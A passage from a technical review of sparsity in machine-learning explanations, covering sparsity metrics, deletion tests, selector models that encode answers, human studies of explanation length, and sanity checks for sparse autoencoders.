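Mass around zero measures how many attributions are small compared with the largest. Drichel and Meyer (2023), in *False Sense of Security*, scaled the attribution sizes to run from 0 to 1 and plotted the share of inputs below each size. The area under this curve equals one minus the average scaled size, and a larger area means a sparser explanation. For the loan, half the inputs are below 0.1 after scaling, and the area is 0.76.

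Effective complexity is the only one of these scores that requires running the model. It is the smallest number of top-ranked inputs that, when held fixed, keep the model's average error below a chosen tolerance. With the 50–50 variants from the anchors example, the decision changes in 7% of cases if only her credit history stays fixed, and never changes if her debt stays fixed too. The effective complexity is therefore 1 at a tolerance of 10% and 2 at a tolerance of 5%.

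Suppose a third applicant has five contributions of −0.6 and three of zero, and his score is also −2.0. If the best possible contribution from each of his inputs is zero, the two explanations compare as follows.

| Score | First applicant | Third applicant | Sparser explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 6 | 5 | Third |
| Effective inputs (from entropy) | 3.9 | 5.0 | First |
| Gini index | 0.61 | 0.38 | First |
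| Mass around zero (area) | 0.76 | 0.38 | First |
| Effective complexity at 5% | 2 | 2 | Neither |

Both rankings are reasonable. A lender who had to list every factor would write a shorter letter to the third applicant, while a lender who wanted to give one main reason would leave out less for the first applicant.

### Six criteria for a sparsity measure

*Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) proposes six criteria for choosing between such scores and tests 15 measures from signal processing against them. Four of the criteria come from research on wealth inequality, which explains some of their names. The table applies each criterion to the first applicant, whose original scores are an L0 of 6, 3.9 effective inputs and a Gini index of 0.61.

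| Criterion | Change to her attributions | Should become | L0 | Effective inputs | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | Move 0.2 from credit history to debt | Less sparse | 6 | 4.1 | 0.60 |
| Scaling | Multiply every size by 10 | No different | 6 | 3.9 | 0.61 |
| Rising Tide | Add 0.1 to every size | Less sparse | 8 | 4.9 | 0.52 |
| Cloning | Write the whole list twice | No different | 12 | 7.9 | 0.61 |
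| Bill Gates | Double the largest size | More sparse | 6 | 2.9 | 0.70 |
| Babies | Add eight inputs at zero | More sparse | 6 | 3.9 | 0.81 |

Only the Gini index met all six criteria in Hurley and Rickard's comparison. L0 met only Scaling and Babies, and it met Babies only because Hurley and Rickard count the zeros in a list instead of the non-zero entries. L0 seems to pass Rising Tide in the table, but a list without zeros would have the same L0 before and after the change. The L1 total, which many training methods penalise, met only Rising Tide.

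The criteria suit signals better than they suit explanations. If the lender collected 92 more facts about each applicant and never used them, the Gini index of this explanation would rise from 0.61 to 0.97, though the applicant's letter would be the same. L0 or the number of effective inputs is a better measure of how much the applicant has to read. Hurley and Rickard themselves call the Cloning criterion arguable for some applications.

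### Pairing sparsity with accuracy

An explanation that lists no inputs has an L0 of 0, the best possible score. One that lists only the applicant's income has an L0 of 1, one effective input and the highest possible Gini index, even though her income counted in her favour. A sparsity score is therefore useful only if we also know how accurate the explanation is.

One way to score sparsity and error together is to fix the number of factors and compare the errors. Koriche and colleagues did this with five non-zero weights. The comparison is fair only if every method keeps to the limit, and they report that MAPLE, another method they tested, consistently exceeded it. One can also fix the acceptable error and look for the smallest explanation that achieves it.

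Both versions depend on which error one measures. Relevance error is the share of matching variants that the model treats differently. Fidelity error is the average squared gap between the explanation's formula and the model over the whole neighbourhood, divided by four, and it is much easier to compute. Koriche and colleagues prove that for explanations whose weights add up exactly to the prediction,

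relevance error ≤ (1 + e^−σ)ᵏ × fidelity error

where k is the number of non-zero weights and σ sets how close the variants stay to the original. At σ = 1, which corresponds to flipping each feature with a probability of 27%, the multiplier is 4.8 for five weights and 23 for ten. A fidelity error of 2% then guarantees a relevance error of at most 10% with five weights, but only 46% with ten. A good fidelity score is therefore a weaker guarantee for a longer explanation, unless the variants stay very close to the original.

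Comparing methods at a single budget can also favour whichever one happens to do well at that length, so researchers often plot error against L0 over a range of budgets. A method is clearly better if its error is lower at every L0. If the curves cross, the better method depends on how many factors the reader will accept. Researchers use similar curves to choose L0 for sparse autoencoders and to compare circuit size with task loss.

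Another score counts the inputs needed to cover a fixed share of the contributions, often 80%. The refused applicant's adverse contributions sum to 3.8. Credit history and debt cover 84% of them, so two inputs are enough. If her income and savings are also counted, the total is 4.6, and it takes three inputs to reach 80%.

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used this measure on image classifiers. It inserted sparse autoencoders into the networks so that the later layers receive only the latents, which it calls concepts. The concepts' contributions add up exactly to each class's score. In one picture of a school bus, for example, a concept for the colour yellow supplied 4.3% of the "school bus" score. Accuracy fell by less than 3% compared with the original networks.

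Parchami-Araghi and colleagues' dictionary for the last block of one network had 16,384 concepts, with at most 16 active at each position in the image. The limit of 16 understates how many concepts an image uses, because different positions can have different concepts. An image with 49 positions could have as many as 784 active. The researchers therefore counted the concepts active anywhere in the image, and found that far fewer were needed to cover 80% of the positive contributions to one class score. This smaller count leaves out concepts that lowered the score, so it could miss a large negative contribution that a positive one cancelled.

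### Deletion and insertion tests

The deletion test, which Zhang ran on pruned vision models, removes inputs from most to least important. The insertion test starts from an empty or typical input and adds the real values in the same order. In both, a faster change in the model's output means a better ranking.

Here are the loan scores when the lender removes or adds the three largest of the applicant's four adverse inputs. "Largest first" is the order credit history, debt, late payment, and "smallest first" is the reverse.

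| Inputs changed | Deletion, largest first | Deletion, smallest first | Insertion, largest first | Insertion, smallest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.4 | −1.5 | −1.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.2 | −0.7 | −2.2 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 1.7 | −2.7 | −2.7 |

With the better ranking, one step reverses the decision in either direction. With the worse one, deletion takes three steps and insertion takes two.

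Drichel and Meyer used a deletion test together with mass around zero. Some malware generates long lists of domain names through which it tries to reach its operators, and their classifier identifies which program generated a name. They compared 20 methods that score how relevant each character is. In the deletion test, they removed up to ten of the most relevant characters and averaged how much of the original prediction survived, so a lower score is better. They did this in two ways, deleting the characters or replacing them with blanks. These are the results for the sparsest method, a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation, and for integrated gradients:

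| | Relevance propagation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Deletion score, characters deleted | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Deletion score, characters blanked | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Sparsity × (1 − deletion score), deleted | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Sparsity × (1 − deletion score), blanked | 0.48 | 0.56 |

On the combined score, the sparsest method fell to third place when Drichel and Meyer deleted characters and to tenth when they replaced them with blanks. Integrated gradients came first both times. They acknowledge that neither way of removing characters is neutral. Deleting a character also shortens the name, and the classifier relies on length. Blanks in the middle of a name never occurred in training.

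An explanation can also score well on a deletion test by naming something that every prediction depends on. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted concepts from an early block, accuracy collapsed after a few deletions. They traced this to a small set of concepts that were active on every image, probably because the autoencoder used them to store an average activation. Removing these concepts damages any prediction, but they don't explain why the network classified an image as a school bus instead of a fire engine. When the researchers repeated the test without deleting these concepts, the sharp fall disappeared. Their ranking still did better than the alternatives, though by less than the first test had suggested.

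One remedy for unfamiliar inputs is to train a new model on inputs with parts removed and use that model to score explanations, but this creates a different problem.

### When the choice of inputs gives away the answer

Some methods train a network, called a selector, to choose the important inputs for each case. A second network, the predictor, predicts the answer from only those inputs. Once trained, the selector can explain a new case very quickly, in one pass. Two well-known examples, L2X and INVASE, train both networks together and reward accurate predictions from few inputs.

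*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) showed how this goes wrong. They trained L2X to explain the classification of handwritten digits with a single pixel per image, and the predictor reached 96.0% accuracy. One pixel contains almost no information about the digit, but the selector had already classified the image and passed the answer to the predictor through its choice of pixel.

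The same thing could happen with loans. Suppose the selector works out the lender's decision from the full application, then shows the predictor only the applicant's job tenure if the decision is refusal, and only her savings if it is approval. The predictor soon learns that being shown job tenure means refusal, whatever the number of years. Its predictions are perfect and L0 is 1. But the refused applicant would be told that the decision depended on her job tenure, which accounted for only 0.1 of the 3.8 points against her.

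Jethani and colleagues prove that the training objective rewards this. If the inputs together fully determine the answer, and there are at least as many inputs as possible answers, then the best solution under a penalty on the number of inputs selected always selects at most one. The selector can also encode degrees of confidence, because eight inputs have 256 possible subsets and each can stand for a different probability.

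In a subtler version, the selector leaves out an input that determines which rule applies. Suppose the lender judges people with a credit history by their income and people without one by their rent payments. The selector passes income to the predictor in the first case and rent in the second. Which input it passes indicates which rule to use, so the selector can omit credit history even though every decision depends on it. Jethani and colleagues give a medical example, in which a blood test for heart damage determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more useful for predicting death.

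### Checks for encoded answers

Training a fresh judge on the selected inputs doesn't solve the problem, because the new judge can learn the same code. Jethani and colleagues proposed EVAL-X, which trains the judge on random selections, keeping each input with a probability of one half regardless of its value. The choice of inputs then carries no information during training, so the judge learns to rely only on the values it sees. If 30% of all applicants are refused and 32% of those with short job tenure are refused, this judge would give the refused applicant a 32% chance of refusal, and the selector would lose its perfect score. Jethani and colleagues also built REAL-X, which trains the selector against such a judge.

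Aahlad Puli and colleagues later defined encoding more generally. Under their definition, an explanation encodes the answer if the choice of inputs carries information about the answer beyond what the displayed values carry. Suppose the lender refuses 60% of applicants without a credit history, and the selector shows "no credit history" only for those it refuses. The value alone implies a 60% chance of refusal, but its selection makes refusal certain. An EVAL-X judge would still score this explanation fairly well, since 60% is twice the overall refusal rate. Encoding would do no harm in a refusal letter, because the applicant already knows the decision, but it matters when researchers use the predictor's success as evidence that the explanation is complete.

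Another safeguard is to score the explanation with the original model while varying the inputs that the explanation leaves out, as Koriche and colleagues do when they measure relevance error. The original model receives no information about which inputs the selector chose, so the choice can't reveal anything to it. With the same 50–50 variants as before, "short job tenure" has a relevance error of 51%, compared with 7% for "no credit history". However, some of the variants may be unlike any real applicant.

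Recent definitions of faithfulness don't always exclude encoding. *TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) explains models that classify or forecast time series, and defines faithfulness as the ability to predict the model's output from the explanation. The selector that shows job tenure for every refusal would meet that definition. The method offers more protection than the definition, because it turns the active concepts back into a time series, which it gives to the original model, and its training penalises differences from the real series. Oublal and colleagues also change individual concepts to see how the output changes. They prove that this ranks two concepts' effects correctly if the approximation error is small enough, but the error would have to be very small when the effects are nearly equal.

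## Do people understand and decide better with fewer factors?

Researchers have tested whether shorter explanations help people by measuring four outcomes: whether people like the explanation, can predict what the model will do, follow the model's advice when it is right, and correct the model when it is wrong. A short explanation can improve one of these outcomes while leaving the others unchanged or making them worse.

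### Four experiments on apartment prices

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 online workers in the United States. The researchers registered their main hypotheses before collecting the data, so they could not change the hypotheses to fit the results.

Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with help from a linear model. The model had two inputs for some participants and eight for others, and only half of each group could see its weights. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two models gave the same rounded prediction for all but one apartment. Any difference in behaviour therefore came almost entirely from how the researchers presented the model.

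The two-input model was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, this gives $1,015,000, which participants saw as $1.0 million. In the first two experiments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

As the researchers had expected, people who could see the two-input model predicted its output most accurately. Their average error was smaller than the other groups' by about 0.9 standard deviations in the first experiment and 1.0 in the second. (The effect sizes here are calculated from the published test statistics.) An effect of 0.9 means that the average person in this group did better than about 80% of people in the other groups. People who could see the eight-input model's weights did worst, even compared with people who saw no weights.

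People who could better predict the model's output did not make better use of it. On ordinary apartments, participants would have been more accurate, on average, if they had copied the model. Yet those who could see how a two-input model worked stayed no closer to their model's predictions than those given an eight-input model whose workings were hidden. In each of the first three experiments, the difference was below 0.1 standard deviations and not statistically significant.

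The third experiment also measured how far people moved towards the model after making a first guess:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first guess| / |model's prediction − first guess|

Someone who guesses $800,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and settles on $900,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. This measure did not differ significantly between the same two groups either.

### Visible weights and missed errors

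The last apartments in each experiment included some with more bathrooms than bedrooms. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, so it valued a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms and 726 square feet at about $1.5 million. In three of the four experiments, people who could see the weight on bathrooms corrected this prediction less than people who could not, even though seeing the weight might have helped them notice the problem.

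| Experiment | What was different | Participants | Reduction in correction when weights were visible (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New York prices | 1,250 | 0.19 |
| 2 | Prices divided by ten | 750 | 0.34 |
| 3 | People guessed every price before they saw the model | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| 4 | No warning | 397 | 0.37 |
| 4 | A warning that the apartment was unusual | 403 | 0.00 |

These effects are small. In the first experiment, the difference was about $37,000 on a prediction of $1.5 million. But the effects run against the common belief that seeing how a model works helps people catch its mistakes.

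Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people missed the odd layout because they were busy reading the weights. That would explain the result of the third experiment, in which participants had already looked at every apartment before they saw the model. Another possible cause was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number you have just seen. People who could predict the model well had just written down its inflated price as their guess of its output.

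The fourth experiment tested the two explanations. The researchers dropped the step in which people guessed the model's prediction, and the harm remained, so anchoring on that guess cannot be the whole cause. They also showed half of the participants a message in red saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message eliminated the difference between visible and hidden models. On a second odd apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, it reduced the difference from 0.35 to 0.16 standard deviations, and the difference was no longer significant.

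All the models in the fourth experiment had two inputs, so even a formula with two weights, about as sparse as an explanation can be, distracted people. The earlier experiments give some support for sparsity when people can see the model, since the group that saw eight weights made the least accurate price estimates. But the researchers found that pattern only after looking at the data.

The participants were members of the public doing one task, and the two-input group had a particular reason to doubt their model, because they could see six facts it ignored. Participants also had to decide on the spot, whereas a developer with more time can use visible weights differently. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the misleading case by reading the formula and seeing that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they note that this would have been harder with a hidden model.

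### Longer rules take more time

A group at Harvard and Google Brain varied the explanations in more detail. They invented rules about aliens so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. One rule might be that an alien wants certain foods when it is rainy and the alien is grumpy. A parallel version used symptoms and medicines. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) asked people to check whether a recommendation followed from the rules. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) also asked people to work out the recommendation themselves, or to decide whether changing one fact would change the answer.

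Longer explanations slowed people down, but new concepts slowed them more. In the second study, each extra line added about one second to the time people needed for a correct answer, and each newly defined concept added about six. Going from two lines to ten added around 10 seconds, and going from one new concept to five added around 20. Mentioning the same condition in several lines had no significant effect.

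People took 8 to 13 seconds longer when the rules gave a name to a repeated condition than when the rules repeated the full condition. For example, a rule could define "windy" as "checking the news or coughing" and then use only the word "windy". The researchers had expected the names to make people faster. The result suggests that an explanation shortened by inventing vocabulary, such as the lender's "shortfall", may take longer to use. However, each name in the experiment appeared only twice after its definition, so readers had little chance to benefit from learning it.

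People also rated longer explanations, and those with more new concepts, as harder to use. Lage and colleagues caution that pay may partly explain these ratings, because participants who finished faster earned more per hour.

Accuracy hardly changed. Lage and colleagues found that length, new concepts and repetition had no significant effect on it. Narayanan and colleagues ran ten tests on accuracy, and two remained significant after a correction for the number of tests, both in the medical version. People made more mistakes with longer explanations but fewer when there were more new concepts, possibly because difficult material makes people concentrate.

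The design made errors unlikely in both studies. The researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed and excluded anyone who failed the practice questions, which left 367 of the 900 people recruited for the second study. The results therefore describe careful readers with as much time as they wanted. An applicant who skims a refusal letter might make mistakes that these participants avoided by slowing down.

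### How many reasons people want

Some methods explain an image classifier with hundreds of concepts, which makes them useful for testing how many factors people can handle. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2023) reported from human studies that explanations became much less useful beyond 32 concepts. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, add that the users in that work preferred only a handful per explanation. People may therefore be able to cope with many more concepts than they want, and both numbers are near or above the four reasons that US credit rules suggest.

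Rachmut, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025) compared much smaller numbers of factors in *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems*. They asked people to imagine that a program had scheduled two meetings for a group of four. The program's explanation for not choosing a different schedule cited the preferences of two, three or four members. Each participant compared the explanation that cited two preferences with a longer one.

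| Comparison | Participants | Found the shorter one easier to understand | Would give the shorter one to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or three preferences | 64 | 64% | 64% |
| Two or four preferences | 63 | 81% | 78% |

Rachmut and colleagues predicted that people would both prefer shorter explanations and understand them better. Their two main questions test only preference, since someone can find an explanation easy and still misunderstand it. In the first comparison, more than a third of people chose three reasons over two.

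Their scheduling method can keep explanations short without omitting reasons that would change the conclusion. To show that the chosen schedule is better, the program lists the costs of the alternative, starting with the largest, and stops as soon as they add up to at least the cost of the chosen schedule. If the chosen schedule costs 2 and one person's preference already gives the alternative a cost of 3, that preference is enough, and any further reasons would be true but unnecessary. In many other explanations, such as the one for the refused loan, a short version leaves out reasons that do change the conclusion.

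### Few concepts or correct concepts?

Panousis and Marcos tested whether people trust sparse explanations more, using classifiers that work in two steps. The classifier first scores a picture for concepts such as "red bill", and then identifies the bird or scene from those scores. They propose a score called Clarity, which is the harmonic mean of three quantities:

- sparsity, the share of available concepts that the classifier does not use for the picture
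- precision, the share of the concepts it does use that human annotators had marked as present
- accuracy, the share of pictures it classifies correctly

A harmonic mean is low whenever any component is low, so a classifier that uses the wrong concepts scores low even if it uses very few.

These qualities often conflict. One bird classifier used about 11 of the 312 available concepts per picture, and 54% of those 11 were correct. Another used about 51, of which only 15% were correct, but it identified 83% of the birds, compared with 77% for the first.

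In their human study, 50 people each looked at 30 pictures, along with the concepts a classifier had used and how much each one contributed. They rated how likely the classification was to be right, from "almost sure it's wrong" to "almost sure it's right". The researchers averaged these ratings for each classifier and called the result trust.

Trust had a correlation of 0.94 with precision and 0.63 with sparsity. The correlation with sparsity was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), but the p-values imply that the comparison covered only eight classifiers, too few to rule out a real effect. Clarity, a score that includes sparsity, had the highest correlation with trust (0.97), but the correlation was also 0.97 when sparsity was left out of the score. Sparser classifiers also tended to be more precise in these experiments, so people may seem to trust short lists partly because they contain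 fewer wrong concepts.

### When people prefer complex explanations

Psychologists have found that people sometimes prefer explanations with fewer causes and sometimes those with more. In a 1993 experiment, Stephen Read and Amy Marcus-Newhall described a woman who was tired, felt sick and had gained weight. People preferred the single explanation that she was pregnant to the combination of a stomach virus, mononucleosis and a lack of exercise.

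Tania Lombrozo later studied the role of probability using invented alien diseases. *Explainable agency* (Blom, Singh and colleagues, 2024) summarises her results: people generally favoured the simpler explanation, but when they had information about probability, they chose the more probable one, even if it was more complex. For example, suppose one disease causes both of an alien's symptoms and affects one alien in 1,000. Two other diseases cause one symptom each, and each independently affects one alien in 20. Both occur together in one alien in 400, so the two-disease explanation is more probable. People in such experiments seem to use simplicity as a clue to the truth and rely on it less when they have better evidence.

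Other researchers found that people prefer complex explanations. Zemla and colleagues collected real explanations from sources including Wikipedia and a Reddit forum for simple explanations. People gave higher ratings to longer explanations and to those with more causal mechanisms. Lim and Oppenheimer described events with either one or three relevant details. People were more satisfied with more complex explanations of both kinds of event, but complexity raised their satisfaction more for events with three details. Lim and Oppenheimer concluded that people expect an explanation to be about as complex as the event.

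Differences in the studies' materials probably explain much of this disagreement. In the pregnancy story and the alien experiments, the short explanation already covers every symptom, so a second disease only adds a coincidence. In an answer about how something works, an extra mechanism may fill a gap between the cause and the effect. Blom and colleagues report a similar suggestion, that people want enough causes to make the effect seem inevitable.

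An explanation can also be simple in more than one sense, such as having few steps or few starting points. Adding that hormonal changes cause the nausea would give the pregnancy explanation more steps but still only one starting point. Someone could therefore prefer this longer version to both pregnancy alone and the three separate illnesses without being inconsistent.

Ratings of real explanations are also harder to interpret than ratings of invented ones. The longer answers on Wikipedia may have been better, and Zemla and colleagues found that people gave higher ratings when the explainer seemed to be an expert. The preference for simplicity also varies by subject. Johnson and colleagues found that it was stronger for explanations of physical systems than of social ones.

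Blom and colleagues studied this question using a reasoning program that detects events such as illegal fishing. Its full chain of logic is hard to read, so they wrote three rules that each remove one type of information. They then tested explanations at different levels of detail on 123 members of the public and five experts. People tended to prefer the more complex explanations, but only after the researchers had removed the low-level logical steps. Participants gave lower ratings to explanations that included common knowledge or unnecessary background, and the experts needed less background than the public.

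Blom and colleagues concluded that the type of information matters more than the amount. This suggests that an applicant refused a loan might prefer a sentence on why a missing credit history counts against them over a fourth reason for the refusal, though none of these studies tested refusal letters.

### Confidence without understanding

If people like short explanations, they might also trust them too much, and the apartment experiments offer a little support for this worry. In the first experiment, people who saw the two-input model were more confident in its predictions than people with the hidden eight-input model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale (0.23 standard deviations). They did not follow it more closely, but visible weights made people worse at correcting the large error. In the second experiment, the difference in confidence was only 0.07 standard deviations and not significant.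 People who saw the two-input model also understood it better, at least in that they could better predict its output.

The results for the bird and scene classifiers are a clearer warning, but about trust rather than length. People's trust had a correlation of −0.47 with the classifiers' accuracy. With so few classifiers this could easily be chance, but there was no sign that people trusted the more accurate ones more. They seem to have judged a classifier by whether its concepts matched the picture, and a classifier can identify the bird even when its concepts don't match.

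Long explanations can mislead people too. Bechlivanidis and colleagues found that people preferred explanations with more concrete detail even when they considered the detail irrelevant to the event. Narayanan and colleagues cite a 2015 study of software that advises doctors, which found that overly detailed explanations increased trust but also led users to rely on the software too much. Short explanations, or none, prevented over-reliance, but users then trusted the software less.

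## Do sparse autoencoders find the features a model uses?

People can trust a classifier because its concepts look right, even when its answers are often wrong. Researchers who read the latents of a sparse autoencoder run a similar risk. Training rewards the autoencoder only for rebuilding the network's activations from few latents, so a latent that responds only to words about deadlines may not be something the network represents, even if it looks like it is. The argument from the network is that the few active parts belong to the network itself, and a readable latent isn't enough to show that.

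### A test with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations from features they had chosen. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each activation was the sum of about 20 features picked at random, each multiplied by a strength. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder on these activations: TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which trains a set of nested dictionaries. They gave each one the correct dictionary size and number of active latents.

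They scored reconstruction by explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

A perfect copy scores 1, and always answering with the mean scores 0. The recovery score for each true feature was the cosine of the angle between its direction and that of the closest latent.

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with an overlap above 0.8. In a more realistic setting, where some features were thousands of times more common than others, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other designs recovered 7 to 9%. All four designs explained 71% of the variance in that setting, so explained variance could not show which dictionary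 was better.

A dictionary can reconstruct activations well with the wrong directions because several wrong directions together can approximate a right one. Suppose one feature is active, and two latents at right angles to each other each have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. Each latent captures 0.6², or 36%, of the feature's squared length, so together they capture 72%, even though neither is close to the feature. An autoencoder that may use only 20 latents for 20 active features can't use two for each, but a latent that lies between several of those features can capture part of each one.

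How often a feature is active also affects whether an autoencoder recovers it. In the realistic setting, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, so an autoencoder that learns only those and roughly approximates the rest will still reconstruct its input well. Korznikov and colleagues found that the recovered features were almost exclusively the most common ones. This is a concern for safety research, where the feature of interest, such as deception, may be rare.

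The test was hard because active features interfered strongly with the reading of others. With 20 features active in 100 dimensions, the interference when reading any other feature is typically about √(20/100), or 0.45 of a feature's strength. In the language model Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, even 200 active features would give only about 0.29. Still, TopK's near-perfect score in the equal-frequency setting shows that the correct features could be recovered despite the interference.

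Korznikov and colleagues also tried a second artificial benchmark, whose features are correlated and arranged in hierarchies. TopK again recovered features best. With 20 active latents, the four designs ranked in the same order on explained variance as on feature recovery, so reconstruction can sometimes indicate how well a design recovers features.

### Random dictionaries on real models

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues asked how well a dictionary could score if it had been unable to learn properly. They trained ordinary autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, along with three handicapped versions:

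- **Frozen decoder.** The latents' directions stay at their random starting values. Training can change only when each latent is active and how strongly.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions can move, but each must keep an overlap of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
- **Frozen encoder.** The weights that determine which inputs activate a latent stay random. Training can change only the thresholds and the directions.

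Researchers ran three tests of sparse autoencoders besides reconstruction. For interpretability, one language model describes a latent from the texts that activate it most, and another uses the description to predict which new texts will activate it. For sparse probing, researchers pick the single latent that best separates texts with a concept from texts without it, and measure how accurately it classifies new texts. For causal editing, they replace some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and check whether the model places Paris in Japan but still says that its people speak French.

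On interpretability, the soft-frozen version scored 0.88 and the trained one 0.90. These are the other results for BatchTopK in the middle of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active latents:

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

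Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained autoencoders. They report baseline scores of 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on editing, compared with 0.72 on both for the trained autoencoders. But the two baseline scores come from different baselines. The frozen decoder did well on probing and badly on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse. Across all their models and layers, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

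The soft-frozen decoder can also learn a good deal. An overlap of 0.8 still allows a component of 0.6 in any other direction. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has an overlap of about 0.02 with a given feature, and training can raise that to about 0.6 within the limit. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that such a latent has practically no chance of reaching an overlap of 0.8 with a particular feature, but an overlap of 0.6 is still far from random. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which allows a component of 0.31, probing scores fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing scores from 0.73 to 0.68.

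The frozen decoder is a stricter test of the directions, though its encoder is trained and its random directions came from a distribution that matched the spread of the real activations. Its probing score is the strongest evidence against the standard tests. Some of the 73,728 latents will track a concept by luck, and the probing test uses the best one.

The editing test has a different weakness. Its score averages whether the targeted fact changes and whether other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. In a later layer of Gemma-2-2B and in Llama-3-8B, the trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53. One frozen dictionary for Llama-3-8B scored 0.485 even though it explained none of the variance and classified texts at chance. The close scores in those layers are therefore weak evidence about whether the trained latents are real.

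Some of the gaps are also too small to interpret. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran each standard test five times on one unchanged autoencoder. On the one-latent probing test, two single runs had to differ by 0.035 to be reliably different, which is more than the gap between 0.69 and 0.72 (though those figures are averages of three runs). The threshold for interpretability was 0.016, so if the same noise applies, the trained dictionary's lead of about 0.02 is only just large enough to be reliable.

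Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". The evidence supports that narrower claim. Random dictionaries can also score well on these tests, so a good score doesn't establish whether a trained dictionary has found the network's features.

### Too few active latents

Limiting the number of active latents can push training towards the wrong features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) prove this with two features in *Sparse but Wrong*. Suppose one feature means "country" and the other means "in North America". Their directions are at right angles, and each has a strength of 1 when active. Of ten inputs, four mention a North American country, four mention a country elsewhere and two mention no country. The autoencoder can use only one latent per input, but both features are active when an input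 mentions a North American country.

One option is a latent that points exactly along "country". Another is a mixed latent, with three parts "country" to two parts "in North America". These are the squared errors:

| Input | Correct latent | Mixed latent |
|---|---|---|
| Country elsewhere (40%) | 0 | 0.31 |
| North American country (40%) | 1 | 0.08 |
| No country (20%) | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.15 |

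The mixed latent has less than half the error, so training will move the autoencoder toward it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso extend the proof to any number of features at right angles to each other. Whenever some inputs have more active features than the autoencoder is allowed to use, a small step away from the correct dictionary reduces the error.

They then trained autoencoders on 50 artificial features, with an average of 11 active at a time. With an L0 of 11, the autoencoder learned every feature. With an L0 of 5, it mixed features that tend to occur together, which affected every latent. It also subtracted features that rarely occur together, so a latent for French poetry might include the "Harry Potter" feature with a negative weight. With an L0 of 18, which the proof doesn't cover, some latents became meaningless mixtures, but many stayed correct.

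Autoencoders also recover more easily from an L0 that starts too high than from one that starts too low. An autoencoder that started with an L0 of 20 and moved gradually to 11 ended with the correct features, but one that started at 2 never fully recovered.

This undermines the usual practice of comparing autoencoders by their curves of error against L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a dictionary from the 50 true features and restricted it to five active latents. Its average squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained dictionary, whose latents mixed features together. Choosing the dictionary with the lower error would therefore have meant rejecting the correct one.

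Nobody knows the right L0 for a real model, meaning the number of latents that should be active at once, so the paper looks for indirect signs. If many latents contain a bit of the same feature, their directions overlap more, so the average overlap between latents should be lowest near the right L0, as it was in the artificial data. In one layer of Gemma-2-2B, the overlap began to rise sharply below about 200 active latents, and sparse probing worked best near the same value. The paper estimates that the right L0 for that layer is 200 to 250 and reports that most public autoencoders use fewer than 100.

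The estimate is rough because in some layers the overlap hardly changes over a wide range of L0. It can rule out values that are much too low but can't identify the best one. There may be no single best value, since at an L0 of 750 some latents seemed to be active too often and others not often enough.

If the estimate is right, a dictionary that reflects the network needs about 200 active latents per token. That is sparse compared with the dictionary's 32,768, but far more than anyone can read. A dictionary with 20 active latents per token would be easier to read, but its latents would be more likely to mix features.

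A wrong L0 can't explain all the failures. Korznikov and colleagues used the correct L0 when they trained autoencoders on artificial data, and the features in that data were independent, so there were no correlations to exploit. In Gemma-2-2B, the autoencoder with a frozen decoder did as well on probing as the fully trained one at an L0 of 225, which is inside the range that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend.

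### Absorption and dense latents

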